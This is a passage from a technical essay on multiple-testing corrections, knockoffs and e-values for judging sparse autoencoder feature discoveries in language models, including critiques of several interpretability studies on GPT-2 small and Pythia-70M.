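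Counting all of these raises the threshold only modestly. With one dictionary of 24,576 features, the Bonferroni threshold is 4.75 standard errors. Searching a dictionary of that size at each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers makes 294,912 tests and raises the threshold to 5.23. Trying three labels at every layer makes 884,736 tests and raises it to 5.43, which is 14% higher than for the single dictionary, with 36 times as many tests. The correction affects rare features more. In the permutation test described earlier, a feature had to fire in at least 20 of the 500 letters to have any chance of passing, and with the largest family it would have to fire in at least 25.

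A researcher can also reduce the number of tests by dropping features, as long as they don't use the labels to choose which ones. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, used a sparse autoencoder to analyse open-ended survey answers and dropped every feature that never fired in them, which left 12,005. Enkhbayar kept only the features with the highest average activation. Keeping the features that differ most between the two groups and correcting only for those would make the correction too weak, because that selection uses the labels.

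Carlson recommends declaring the model, the dictionary and any filter in advance. He doubts that trying many dictionaries would help anyone cherry-pick, because different dictionaries tend to contain similar features. That is plausible for strong effects, but a borderline feature may pass in one dictionary and fail in another, so a researcher who tries five still gets several chances to find one that passes.

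Sometimes it makes sense to split the family of tests. Guo and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure separately within each task, which is reasonable if each task is a separate question. But if none of their eleven tasks had any real features and the tasks were independent, there would still be a 43% chance of a discovery in at least one. A claim that at least one task has real features would need a correction across all eleven.

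### Which error rate to control

The family-wise error rate suits a paper's main claims. If the abstract names one feature as the model's complaint detector, readers will remember that feature, so the researcher should want a small chance of any false positive. For screening, the false discovery rate is a better fit because a later experiment will test every candidate, and a few false ones only waste some computation.

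A false discovery rate applies to the whole list of discoveries, so picking from the list afterwards is risky. Suppose 1,000 features really differ between complaints and other letters, and the tests find them all. Controlling the rate at 5% then allows another 50 or so false discoveries. If the researcher sets aside features for words like "refund" as too obvious and writes up the 60 that seem surprising, most of those 60 could be false.

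The false discovery rate is also an average over imagined repetitions of the experiment, and the proportion of false discoveries can vary widely between repetitions when a dictionary contains many near-copies. Suppose 50 features have real and obvious effects, 20,000 null features come in 100 groups of 200 identical copies, and the rest are silent. In about 95% of experiments, Benjamini–Hochberg finds only the 50 real features. In the other 5%, it also selects all 200 copies in one group, so 80% of the discoveries are false. The false discovery rate is 4%, even though the proportion of false discoveries in any single experiment is either 0% or 80%. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, gives a general limit that follows from the average. At a false discovery rate of 5%, the chance that half or more of the discoveries are false is at most 10%.

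Hemerik also describes a method for researchers who do want to pick from the list. It gives a lower bound on the number of real effects in every possible subset, and all the bounds hold at once with 95% confidence, so the researcher can choose a subset after seeing the results. In an example with 4,088 tests, a standard family-wise method made 54 discoveries, while the bounds showed at least 104 real effects overall, including at least 90 among the 100 smallest p-values. The version he used requires an assumption about dependence, but he thinks cases that violate it are hard to find.

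### Four procedures on ten p-values

Suppose there are m tests and the researcher wants an error rate of α, here 0.05.

- **Bonferroni** rejects every null hypothesis with a p-value of at most α/m. Each true null has at most an α/m chance of passing, and there are at most m of them, so the chance that any passes is at most α.
- **Holm** sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), then α/(m − 2), and so on. It stops at the first failure and rejects everything before it.
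- **Benjamini–Hochberg** compares the i-th smallest p-value with iα/m. It finds the largest i that passes and rejects that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values, even if some of them missed their own thresholds.
- **Benjamini–Yekutieli** does the same after dividing every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. This sum is 2.93 for ten tests and 10.7 for 24,576.

If N of the m hypotheses are true nulls, at most m − N other hypotheses come before the first true null in Holm's ordered list, so the threshold there is at most α/N. Holm can reject a true null only if the first one's p-value meets that threshold, and the chance that any of the N true nulls has a p-value that small is at most α. Holm therefore gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni, and it never rejects fewer hypotheses.

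Benjamini–Hochberg chooses its threshold by estimating what share of the passing features are false positives. At a p-value threshold of t, about mt of m null features would pass by chance, so if R features pass in total, the estimated share is mt/R. The procedure uses the largest t that keeps this estimate at or below α.

The table shows the threshold for each of ten p-values.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
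|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.0053 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.0084 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.034 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.0350 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.041 | 0.0050 | 0.0167 | 0.0400 | 0.0137 |
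| 9 | 0.30 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 | 0.0450 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0171 |
| **Discoveries** | 8 uncorrected | 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 |

Holm stops at the fifth p-value, which is just above its threshold. Benjamini–Hochberg counts the sixth as a discovery, although 0.031 is above 0.030, because the seventh is below its own threshold. At a threshold of 0.034, one would expect 0.34 false discoveries among the seven, or 4.9%. Including the eighth would raise the proportion to 5.1%.

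Software usually reports an adjusted p-value for each hypothesis, which is the smallest α at which the procedure would reject it. For the sixth feature, this is 0.31 under Bonferroni and 0.049 under Benjamini–Hochberg. Hemerik warns that an adjusted p-value has no meaning by itself because it may depend on the other p-values in the family. He also warns that the researcher has to fix α before looking at the results.

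Despite its reputation for being too strict, Benjamini–Yekutieli identifies at least as many features as Bonferroni whenever Bonferroni identifies at least 11 of 24,576. Its threshold for the smallest p-value is 10.7 times stricter than Bonferroni's, which makes it too strict for detecting a single feature, but its thresholds rise with rank and are looser than Bonferroni's from the 11th feature on. However, it offers a weaker guarantee than Bonferroni.

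### Do features meet the positive-dependence condition?

Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Yekutieli are valid under any dependence between tests. Benjamini–Hochberg is guaranteed to be valid if the tests are independent or satisfy positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). Roughly, PRDS requires that when the p-value of a true null is low, the other p-values tend to be low too. For one-sided tests with jointly normal test statistics, PRDS holds exactly when no true null's statistic is negatively correlated with any other test's statistic.

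Overlapping features tend to satisfy this condition because near-copies rise and fall together, but features that split one concept may not. For example, a larger dictionary might replace a general complaint feature with one for late deliveries and another for faulty goods, and a letter about one may seldom mention the other.

The condition cannot hold when the same number of features fire on every token. In the GPT-4o dictionary described earlier, only 64 features fire on any one token. If exactly 64 always fire, the firing frequencies in each letter add up to 64, so the differences in frequency between complaints and other letters add up to zero across the dictionary. The covariances between one feature's difference and all the others must then add up to minus the variance of that difference. Every feature whose difference varies is therefore negatively correlated with at least one other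 feature, which the condition does not allow for true nulls.

The violation may be small. If all 24,576 features had the same variance, the average correlation between two of them would be about −0.00004, although particular pairs could be much more negatively correlated. Dictionaries trained with a penalty on activity have no exact budget, but when one feature accounts for part of an activation, it still leaves less for the others to account for.

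Chi, Ramdas and Wang (2022) studied this kind of competition in *Multiple testing under negative dependence*. One of their examples, a fixed number of balls thrown into many bins, is close to a fixed number of features firing on each token. They proved that when the null p-values are negatively dependent, Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% has a false discovery rate of at most 31%, however many tests there are. For arbitrary dependence, the bound is 5% times 10.7, or 53%, and *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) notes that no general proof can improve on this factor. A real dictionary mixes positive and negative correlations, so only the 53% bound is guaranteed to hold.

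The usual proofs for positive dependence don't carry over to two-sided tests, such as a test for features that fire either more or less in complaints. In these tests, both unusually high and unusually low scores get low p-values. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (2026) explains that the proofs fail because these two cases shift a correlated score in opposite directions. Statisticians long believed that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still worked for normally distributed scores with any correlations, and *Dependence-Aware False Discovery Rate Control in Two-Sided Gaussian Mean Testing* (2025) cites several simulation studies that supported this belief.

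*How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026) disproves that belief and also reports an earlier counterexample by Dobriban, in which the false discovery rate exceeds 0.0104 when the target is 0.01. An excess of about 4% of the target would hardly matter in practice. The counterexample also needed careful construction, with real effects that produce more discoveries exactly when the null scores are most spread out. It does not bound how far the false discovery rate for a dictionary could exceed the target, but together with the simulations it suggests that two-sided testing is a minor worry compared with the quality of the p-values.

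Benjamini–Hochberg is a sensible default for screening. If correlations are never negative, a researcher can restore the guarantee by running it twice, each time at half the level, once to find features that fire more in complaints and once to find features that fire less. *Anchored multiple testing* (2026) uses this option as its starting point. If correlations may be negative, *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) offers a version of Benjamini–Yekutieli that also allows any dependence and never finds fewer features than the original. A later section covers two other alternatives, knockoffs and e-values.

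### Correcting p-values from pooled tokens

All these guarantees assume that each p-value is valid by itself. In the 500-document example, the design effect is 10.95, so a token-level score of z standard errors is actually z/√10.95, or z/3.31, standard errors.

If the labels are random, all 24,576 features are null. An uncorrected test rejects when the token-level score is beyond 1.96 in either direction, which is only 0.59 true standard errors. Under a normal distribution, 55% of null features exceed that threshold. The Bonferroni threshold of 4.75 is only 1.44 true standard errors, and 15% of null features exceed it.

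The Benjamini–Hochberg threshold depends on how many features pass. If a share r passes, the p-value threshold is 0.05r, so the researcher needs the r at which a share r of the p-values falls below 0.05r. Trying r = 0.5 gives a threshold of 0.025, or 2.24 token-level standard errors. That is 0.68 true standard errors, which 50% of null features exceed, so r = 0.5 is very nearly the solution. The same reasoning gives the figures for the other procedures.

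| Procedure at 0.05 | Token-level score needed | True standard errors | Share of null features rejected | Number rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.96 | 0.59 | 55% | 13,600 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.24 | 0.68 | 50% | 12,200 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 3.16 | 0.95 | 34% | 8,400 |
| Holm | 4.72 | 1.43 | 15% | 3,800 |
| Bonferroni | 4.75 | 1.44 | 15% | 3,700 |

All of these discoveries are false, so the false discovery rate after Benjamini–Hochberg is 100% instead of 5%. If the letters were 2,000 tokens long and ρ were still 0.05, 64% of null features would pass Bonferroni. With document-level p-values, Bonferroni would yield no discoveries in at least 95% of such experiments.

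The researcher couldn't fix this by choosing a stricter threshold either, because each feature would need its own. With the design effects calculated earlier, a null feature like the comma feature would pass the token-level Bonferroni test about once in 17,000 tries, while one like the French feature would pass 66% of the time. To give both the intended error rate, the threshold would have to be 5.6 token-level standard errors for the comma-like feature and 51 for the French-like one.

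*Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) computes clustered standard errors first and then corrects for multiple tests, which is the right order. It tests whether asking a chatbot for one style, such as a professional tone, also changes another, such as friendliness. It runs 156 tests for each of 16 combinations of model and subject, or 2,496 in all. Of these, 1,798 were significant with clustered standard errors, 1,400 after Holm correction and 1,347 after Bonferroni. One pair of styles had a clustered p-value of 0.059, so it was not significant even before correction. Another had a clustered p-value of 0.0025, which Bonferroni raised to 0.39. Each combination is corrected separately, so the 5% limit on the chance of any false positive applies to each combination and not to the study as a whole.

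### An audit of GPT-2's failures

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, looked for features that fire differently when GPT-2 small fails at a task. They used a 24,576-feature dictionary and 300 prompts that name two people and stop just before naming the one who receives something. The model got 239 right and 61 wrong. For each prompt, they averaged each feature's activation over the last three tokens, so each prompt contributed one value per feature. They then compared failures with successes and applied the Holm correction, because they planned to interpret each significant feature by hand and wanted few false positives.

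After Holm correction, 146 features remained significant. If every feature were null, an uncorrected 5% threshold would produce about 1,229 false discoveries, whereas with Holm the chance of any false discovery would be at most 5%. Chance variation between independent prompts therefore can't explain the 146 features.

The figure of 1,229 is probably too high for this experiment. If all the features had been active and null, about 84% would have had a standardised difference between −0.2 and 0.2 by chance. The audit found 96% in that range, which suggests many features were inactive or nearly inactive on such similar prompts.

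The prompts were not independent in the sense a general claim requires. A program generated them from four templates, 29 names, eight places and eight objects, and one object accounted for most of the failures. GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone hands over "the keys", and on 19 of the other 255. The top feature, number 17,491, had a corrected p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. It is labeled "cryptographic keys" and is essentially inactive unless the prompt mentions keys.

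That p-value is valid for a claim about prompts from this generator, since the program drew each prompt separately. But a claim about why GPT-2 fails at the task has to hold for other objects, and the sample contains only eight. A feature that responds to just one object has a one in eight chance of responding to the object that causes the most failures, so a permutation test that shuffled failure rates among the objects could not give it a p-value below 0.125.

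When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the 45 prompts about keys, the number of significant features fell from 146 to 5. Part of that drop reflects lost power, because only 19 failures remained and their cautious version of the t-test then required a score of about 6.9 standard errors instead of 5.3. Still, most of the 146 discoveries seem to be repeated detections of the same fact about one word.

They also reran the audit with five random seeds, including the original. GPT-2 failed on at least 75% of the prompts about keys in every run, but feature 17,491 ranked first only once. Three other features ranked first in the other four runs, all with similar scores in the original run. The new seeds reused the same eight objects, so the results confirm the effect of "the keys" but don't show what would happen with other words.

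Two further checks counted against the feature as an explanation. Ablating it on the 45 prompts reduced the number of correct answers from three to two, whereas ablating a cause of the failures should have increased it. A classifier using the model's raw activations predicted failure as well as one using the 100 highest-ranked features. Moghadasi and Ghaderi report all this and present the feature as a correlate of failure, which fairly reflects their evidence.

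### Allowing a few false discoveries

The k-family-wise error rate is the probability of making k or more false discoveries. Controlling it is a compromise between guarding against any false discovery, which is the case k = 1, and controlling their average share. The simplest procedure for m tests rejects every null hypothesis with a p-value of at most kα/m. The expected number of false discoveries is then at most kα, so by Markov's inequality the probability of k or more is at most α. This bound holds under any dependence between the tests, which makes the procedure attractive for dictionaries whose features overlap and compete.

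For 24,576 features and k = 5, the threshold falls from 4.75 to 4.41 standard errors. Hemerik points out that the guarantee allows k − 1 false discoveries, so a researcher could name any four features at random and still satisfy it. The guarantee therefore provides no evidence that any feature in a list of four is a true discovery, and for a list of five it only limits the chance that all five are false.

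Carlson's method gains more by estimating the dependence from the data. In one application, he reanalysed an experiment in which 1,033 people read a tweet by someone who had joined a campaign against defunding the police, then explained why that person had joined. The tweet mentioned an article supporting the campaign and indicated that the person had joined either before or after reading it, depending on the version. Carlson recorded whether each of the 12,005 features fired anywhere in each answer, which gave one yes or no per participant for each feature. He then compared the two groups.

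To set the threshold, he multiplied each participant's deviations from the average by a random number, using the same number for all of that participant's features, and added up the results for each feature. He recorded the fifth-largest score and repeated this 10,000 times to see how high that score gets by chance. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the recorded scores. Like the Westfall–Young method, this preserves the correlations between features.

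Carlson found two features with k = 1 and 11 with k = 5. The simple rule with k = 5 would require 4.26 standard errors, and by his published scores only three of the 11 reach that. The other eight passed because his cut-off was lower. Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% would keep only the top two, unless many more features fell slightly short of his cut-off.

In return, the guarantee allows up to four of the 11 to be false. Seven of the 11 descriptions also mention an article, so they represent fewer than 11 distinct findings. The most informative may be a feature for words such as "might" and "could". The share of answers with this feature differed by 13 percentage points between the two groups, which Carlson takes as a sign that one version of the tweet left people guessing about the person's reasons. Carlson's proof requires a large sample and a small, fixed k, so the method can't be used to allow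 hundreds of false discoveries in a broad screen.

### Document-level tests with a false discovery rate

Historians of science have used a design that would suit such a screen. In *Tracing individual knowledge trajectories in a changing field*, Schlattmann and Vogl (2026) compared the vocabulary of 50 physicists with that of their field, using about 180,000 records on general relativity and gravitation from 1911 to 2000. For each two-year period, they ranked words by how much they set an author apart. A word can rank highly because it appears in most of the author's papers or because a single paper repeats it, which is the same problem as with the cat feature.

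Schlattmann and Vogl therefore tested the top words treating each document as one observation, using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances. They applied Benjamini–Hochberg within each period at a false discovery rate of 20%. Many authors had few papers in a given period, and a stricter rate would have left almost no words, so they treat the surviving words as candidates for closer study.

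That is a reasonable use of a lenient threshold, but the actual false discovery rate may be higher than 20%. They tested the words that ranked highest in the same texts, and if they corrected only for those words, they left out the rest of the vocabulary they had ranked. The number of families also matters. Each author was active in at least nine periods, so if each combination of author and period formed a separate family, there were at least 450. Even if no author differed from the field, about 90 of those families would produce at least one false discovery.

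A researcher with the 500 letters could avoid both problems by testing all active features as a single family, using each feature's firing frequency in each letter as one observation. Controlling the false discovery rate at 20% would then produce a shortlist for ablation experiments.

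## Knockoffs, e-values and stopping early

The corrections described so far test each feature by itself. If a dictionary has thirty overlapping features for angry wording, Benjamini–Hochberg may report thirty discoveries that reflect one fact about complaints. Knockoffs let a researcher test which features carry information about the label that the other features lack, without calculating p-values. E-values also replace p-values, and they suit ablation experiments, where every prompt takes computation and a researcher would like to stop once the evidence is strong enough.

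### How knockoffs work

*Panning for Gold* (2016), which introduced Model-X knockoffs, calls a feature null if the label is independent of it given the values of all the other features. Exclamation marks might be common in complaints only because angry people write them. A feature for exclamation marks would then pass an ordinary test of association with complaints, but it is null if another feature fully captures anger. A feature can also fail such a test without being null. If a label is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, the coins together determine the label, but testing them one at a time would miss both because neither predicts it alone.

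Under this definition, if two features are exact copies, each is null given the other, even if both track complaints perfectly. If the same number of features fire on every token, the firing frequencies in a letter have a fixed sum. The other frequencies then determine each one exactly, so every feature in the full dictionary is null. A researcher can avoid this second problem by using average activations instead of firing frequencies.

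The method has four steps:

1. Generate a knockoff of every feature without looking at the labels. The knockoffs must have the swap property, which means that exchanging any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged.
2. Train one classifier to predict the label from the features and knockoffs together, usually with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero.
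3. For each feature, calculate W, the absolute size of its coefficient minus that of its knockoff's coefficient.
4. Select the features whose W exceeds a threshold.

Shuffling a feature's values between documents doesn't produce a valid knockoff, because it destroys the feature's correlations with other features. The exclamation-mark feature predicts complaints because it correlates with anger, so a fair control must have the same correlation.

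For normally distributed features with covariance matrix Σ, there is an exact recipe:

knockoffs = X − XΣ⁻¹D + noise with covariance 2D − DΣ⁻¹D

Here X is the row of feature values for one document, with each feature's average subtracted, and D is a diagonal matrix. Larger entries in D make the knockoffs less like the originals, but they can't exceed a limit set by Σ. For two standardised features with a correlation of 0.6, both diagonal entries of D can be 0.8. The first feature's knockoff is then −0.25 times the first feature, plus 0.75 times the second, plus noise with variance 0.6. This knockoff has a correlation of 0.6 with the second feature, as the first feature does, but a correlation of only 0.2 with the first feature.

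If the two features had a correlation of 0.99, the limit would be 0.02, so each knockoff would have a correlation of 0.98 with its original and the classifier could hardly tell them apart. The simplest version of the recipe uses the same entry for every feature, so one pair of near-copies weakens the test for all the other features.

Swapping a null feature with its knockoff reverses the sign of W but doesn't change the distribution of the data, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many null features have W at or above t. The knockoff+ rule uses the smallest t for which

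(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the target false discovery rate. For example, let q be 0.2 and let the W values be 3.1, 2.8, 2.5, 2.2, 1.9, −1.7, 1.6, 1.5, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, −0.9 and 0.8. At t = 1.1, ten values are high enough and one is low enough, so the ratio is 2/10 and passes. Every smaller t fails, so the researcher selects ten features.

Because of the added 1, the rule selects at least 1/q features if it selects any, which means at least 10 at q = 0.1 and 20 at q = 0.05. The ordinary knockoff threshold omits the 1 and can select fewer, but it controls only a modified error rate, the expected value of the number of false discoveries divided by the total number of discoveries plus 1/q.

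### The 129 features in Pythia-70M

Enkhbayar applied knockoff+ to the language model Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The dictionary has 32,768 features. Estimating their covariances reliably requires more sentences than features, so he kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. At q = 0.1, the rule selected 129 of them, with a threshold of 0.158. He concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and the rest don't. He also says that the guarantee doesn't assume normality.

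But the guarantee does depend on the features' distribution. Barber, Candès and Samworth explain in *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) that it holds if the researcher knows that distribution exactly and the rows of data are independent. Enkhbayar drew his knockoffs from a normal distribution, but sparse autoencoder activations are mostly zero and never negative. His third-ranked feature fires on only 5% of inputs. A normal knockoff of that feature would almost never be exactly zero and would often be negative, so the swap property fails.

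This mismatch can produce false discoveries. Suppose sentiment depends on whether an anger feature exceeds some level, and an exclamation-mark feature fires only above that level. The exclamation-mark feature is null because it adds no information about sentiment once the anger feature is known. A linear classifier will still use it, because a single coefficient on anger can't represent a sudden jump. The normal knockoff reproduces only the feature's linear correlation with anger, so the classifier tends to rely more on the null feature than on its knockoff.

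Knockoffs can still limit false discoveries when the estimated feature distribution is imperfect. Barber and colleagues prove that the error in each feature's estimated distribution given the others limits how far the false discovery rate can exceed its target, and they note that the actual rate may be much lower than their bound. They also cite examples where matching only averages and covariances failed for features with many extreme values. Their theory requires estimating the distribution from separate data, but Enkhbayar estimated the covariances from the same 4,096 sentences used in the analysis. A researcher can easily fix this by running the model on as much additional unlabelled text as needed. To test the normal approximation, the researcher could keep the real activations, invent labels that depend on 50 known features, and count how many selected features are not among the 50.

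The 75% figure has a separate problem, because failing to select a feature doesn't show that it is null. W was positive for 332 of the 512 features, so it was negative for at most 180. If the knockoffs were valid, roughly equal numbers of null features would have positive and negative W, which suggests that at least about 150 features were not null. Other features may carry information about sentiment but count as null because a similar feature carries the same information. Enkhbayar also describes the features with the most negative W as misleading, but about half of null features have a negative W by chance.

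The gap in average W between the selected and rejected features is weaker evidence than it looks, because he had sorted the features by W. The selected features' average is 1.79 standard deviations higher, which he calls a large and meaningful separation. Sorting pure normal noise and comparing the top quarter with the rest gives a gap of about 2.7 by the same formula.

The other number is a classification accuracy of 77.4%, measured on the training data. According to a figure caption, this came from the selected features alone, but according to the main text, it came from a classifier using all 512 features and their knockoffs. Ordinary least squares fitted to 4,096 random labels would classify about 72% of them correctly with 1,024 inputs of pure noise, and about 57% with 129. Enkhbayar's penalised classifier would overfit less, but it would need to be tested on new sentences to show how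 much the features predict.

Even a valid selection would show only that these features help predict sentiment. Enkhbayar acknowledges that this doesn't establish that the model uses them. He also reports a single random draw of knockoffs, and another draw could select a different set of features. The solution to that problem uses e-values.

### E-values and the e-BH rule

Suppose ablating a feature has no systematic effect, so the probability of the correct answer is equally likely to fall or rise on each prompt. A researcher starts with $1 and, before each prompt, bets half of the current money at even odds that the probability will fall. A correct bet multiplies the money by 1.5, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.5. The expected amount stays at $1, so the chance of having $20 or more after a fixed number of prompts is at most 1 in 20.

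The final amount is an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one when the null hypothesis is true. An e-value of 20 is therefore enough to reject a single null hypothesis at the 5% level. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values and called the result e-BH. For K features and a target rate of α, it sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which

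k-th largest e-value ≥ K/(kα)

It then selects the top k features. This keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below α. If the rule selects R features, each has an e-value of at least K/(αR). Each false discovery adds 1/R to the share, and 1/R is at most α/K times that feature's e-value. There are at most K null features, each with an expected e-value of at most one, so their expected contributions sum to at most α.

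This argument requires no assumption about how the features depend on each other, so it still holds when features compete for a fixed number of firings. But the threshold is high. With 89 candidates and α = 0.05, a single discovery requires an e-value of 1,780, and six discoveries require about 297 each. An e-value built from the half-money bets reaches 297 after 15 correct bets in a row, or after about 31 prompts if ablation lowers the probability on 80% of them.

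E-BH is a poor choice if the researcher starts with good p-values. Under one valid conversion, 1/√p − 1, an e-value of 297 requires a p-value of about 0.000011, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg would accept the sixth-smallest of 89 p-values at 0.0034. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that e-BH's actual false discovery rate is often far below its target, so it misses real effects.

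E-values can also reduce the effect of randomness in the knockoffs. Ren and Barber (2022) prove in *Derandomized knockoffs* that knockoff+ is a form of e-BH. Each selected feature gets a score equal to the number of candidates divided by one plus the number of features with W at or below −t, and every other feature gets zero. In the Pythia study, this score is at least 42.7 for each of the 129 features, and the e-BH threshold is 39.7. The scores are e-values in a slightly looser sense, which is enough for e-BH. A researcher can generate many sets of knockoffs, average each feature's scores, and apply e-BH to the averages. A feature selected with only half of the sets would usually drop out.

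### Six features by e-BH and none by knockoffs

In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera compared knockoffs with e-values on GPT-2 small, using the same name-completion task as the audit of its failures. Khera ran the model with and without each of 89 candidate features and calculated e-values from the paired results. At a target false discovery rate of 0.05, e-BH selected six features. Knockoffs based on a normal distribution selected none on the same data.

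The two methods test different hypotheses, so this doesn't directly compare their power. Khera's e-values test whether the model needs a feature to perform the task, while knockoffs test whether the feature's activation adds information about the label. A feature could have a real effect when ablated and still be null for knockoffs because a near-copy carries the same information.

The minimum number of discoveries could also explain the result. Knockoff+ at q = 0.05 must select at least 20 of the 89 features or none. If only six features were real, it would almost certainly select none, however clearly they stood out. Selecting exactly six is possible only if q is at least 1/6. The ordinary knockoff threshold has no such minimum, so it could select six features that clearly stood out. Khera's abstract gives neither the knockoff level nor the threshold, so the zero is weak evidence about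 knockoffs.

*Panning for Gold* describes a test without this minimum, which is useful when a researcher expects few discoveries. The test repeatedly replaces one feature's values with random draws from their distribution given the other features, and recalculates a measure of the feature's importance each time. This produces a p-value for each feature, but it still requires knowing the features' distribution.

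Khera's other evidence is encouraging but limited. Five of the six selected features have published interpretations that fit the task, though this would be more persuasive if few of the other 83 candidates had interpretations that fit equally well. In a synthetic task with known answers, e-BH made no false discoveries in any of ten runs, which is consistent with its reputation for being conservative.

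### Checking results as they arrive

An ordinary test has the right error rate only if the researcher fixes the sample size in advance. Suppose a researcher tests for an ablation effect at the 5% level after every 100 prompts, up to 1,000, and stops at the first significant result. If there is no effect, the chance of a false positive is about 19%. Even testing twice raises it to about 8%, and with enough repeated tests it approaches 100%, because random variation can produce a significant result each time.

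The betting account doesn't have this problem because it is an e-process. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) defines an e-process as a running measure of evidence that is still an e-value whenever the researcher decides to stop. If the null hypothesis is true, the account has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 (Ville's inequality), so the researcher can check it after every prompt.

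A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval at every sample size, and with 95% probability all of the intervals contain the true value. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies two kinds to interpretability experiments whose scores lie between 0 and 1. A Hoeffding sequence divides the 5% error allowance among all possible sample sizes and uses only the range of the scores. A betting sequence keeps a separate betting account against each possible value of the true average and rules out a value when its account reaches 20 times the starting amount. Its intervals narrow faster when the scores vary little.

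One experiment tested circuits of attention heads on the same name-completion task. It ran GPT-2 small on altered prompts and restored the circuit's activations from the original prompts. The score was the fraction of the model's original preference for the correct name recovered this way, clipped to between 0 and 1. To certify that a circuit exceeds a given score, testing continues until the whole confidence interval lies above that score.

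| Circuit | Average recovery | Samples to certify 0.90, betting | Samples to certify 0.90, Hoeffding | Samples to certify 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | 110 | Over 2,000 | 840 |
| 7 heads | 0.959 | 118 | Over 2,000 | 1,545 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 102 | 1,875 | 357 |

At 2,000 samples, the Hoeffding intervals extended 0.070 on either side of the estimate and the betting intervals about 0.005. A Hoeffding interval for a sample size fixed in advance would extend 0.030, so allowing the researcher to stop at any time more than doubles the Hoeffding interval's width. Asiaee also simulated a researcher who checked every 10 samples and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting sequence contained the true value in 96.6% of 500 runs.

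A narrow interval applies only to the intervention the researcher chose. In another experiment, Asiaee reduced one layer of a digit classifier from 512 units to 256 and tested whether it still matched the original when values from a second image replaced some of its internal values. When each unit's value had a 10% chance of being replaced, the best reduced network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time, and 64 samples were enough to certify 90% agreement. When the chance was 50%, agreement fell to 68.9%.

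Stopping early is more complicated with many features. With one hypothesis, a researcher who continues too long can still use the account's highest value, because Ville's inequality covers it. With e-BH, using each feature's highest value breaks the guarantee on the false discovery rate. Tavyrikov and colleagues constructed a case with two null features in which that rate was about 1.08 times its target, though the excess didn't appear in their simulation of 200 hypotheses. They restore the guarantee by shrinking each highest value, which considerably reduces power. For six discoveries among 89 features, the highest value of each of the six would have to reach about 32,000 instead of 297 under one of their formulas.

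### When prompts share templates

Researchers still have to identify the independent unit when they use knockoffs or e-values. Suppose a researcher runs knockoffs with every token of the 500 letters as a separate row. The French feature fires throughout French letters, and those letters may by chance include a few extra complaints. The knockoff gets fresh noise at every token, so it reproduces this chance association less strongly. The French feature then tends to score higher than its knockoff even if it is null.

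The remedy is to use one row per letter or, with templates, one randomly chosen prompt per template. The researcher can repeat the analysis with different prompts, average the resulting e-values and apply e-BH. *High-Dimensional Knockoffs Inference for Time Series Data* (2021) takes a similar approach with economic data. It analyzes subsamples whose rows are nearly independent and combines the results through e-values. Using one prompt per template works with hundreds of templates, but a handful would supply too few rows to train the classifier.

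E-values fail differently. Wang and Ramdas explain that averaging e-values is always valid, but multiplying them requires each new one to have an expected value of at most one given the earlier ones. For example, ablating a feature might lower the probability of the correct answer on every prompt from half of all possible templates and raise it on every prompt from the other half. The feature has no systematic effect across templates, but if the first 15 prompts come from one template, the researcher has a 50% chance of winning every bet, which brings the account to 438.

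The solution is to average within templates and multiply across them:

1. Draw a template at random and generate several prompts from it.
2. Run each prompt with and without each feature.
3. For each feature, calculate the factor by which each prompt alone would multiply the account, such as 1.5 or 0.5, and average these factors over the template's prompts.
4. Multiply each feature's account by its average.
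5. Apply e-BH to all the accounts, then stop or draw another template.

Each step should update the running e-values of all the features. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, point out that a feature's running e-value may be valid given that feature's own history but not given the history of every feature, and the researcher uses the full history to decide when to stop. If one feature's result on a template helps predict another's result on the next prompt, the stopping rule can use that information. They prove that e-BH remains valid if the results at each step are independent of everything earlier, given that step's input. Features can still depend on each other within a step. Independently drawn templates satisfy this condition, but prompts that share a template can violate it.

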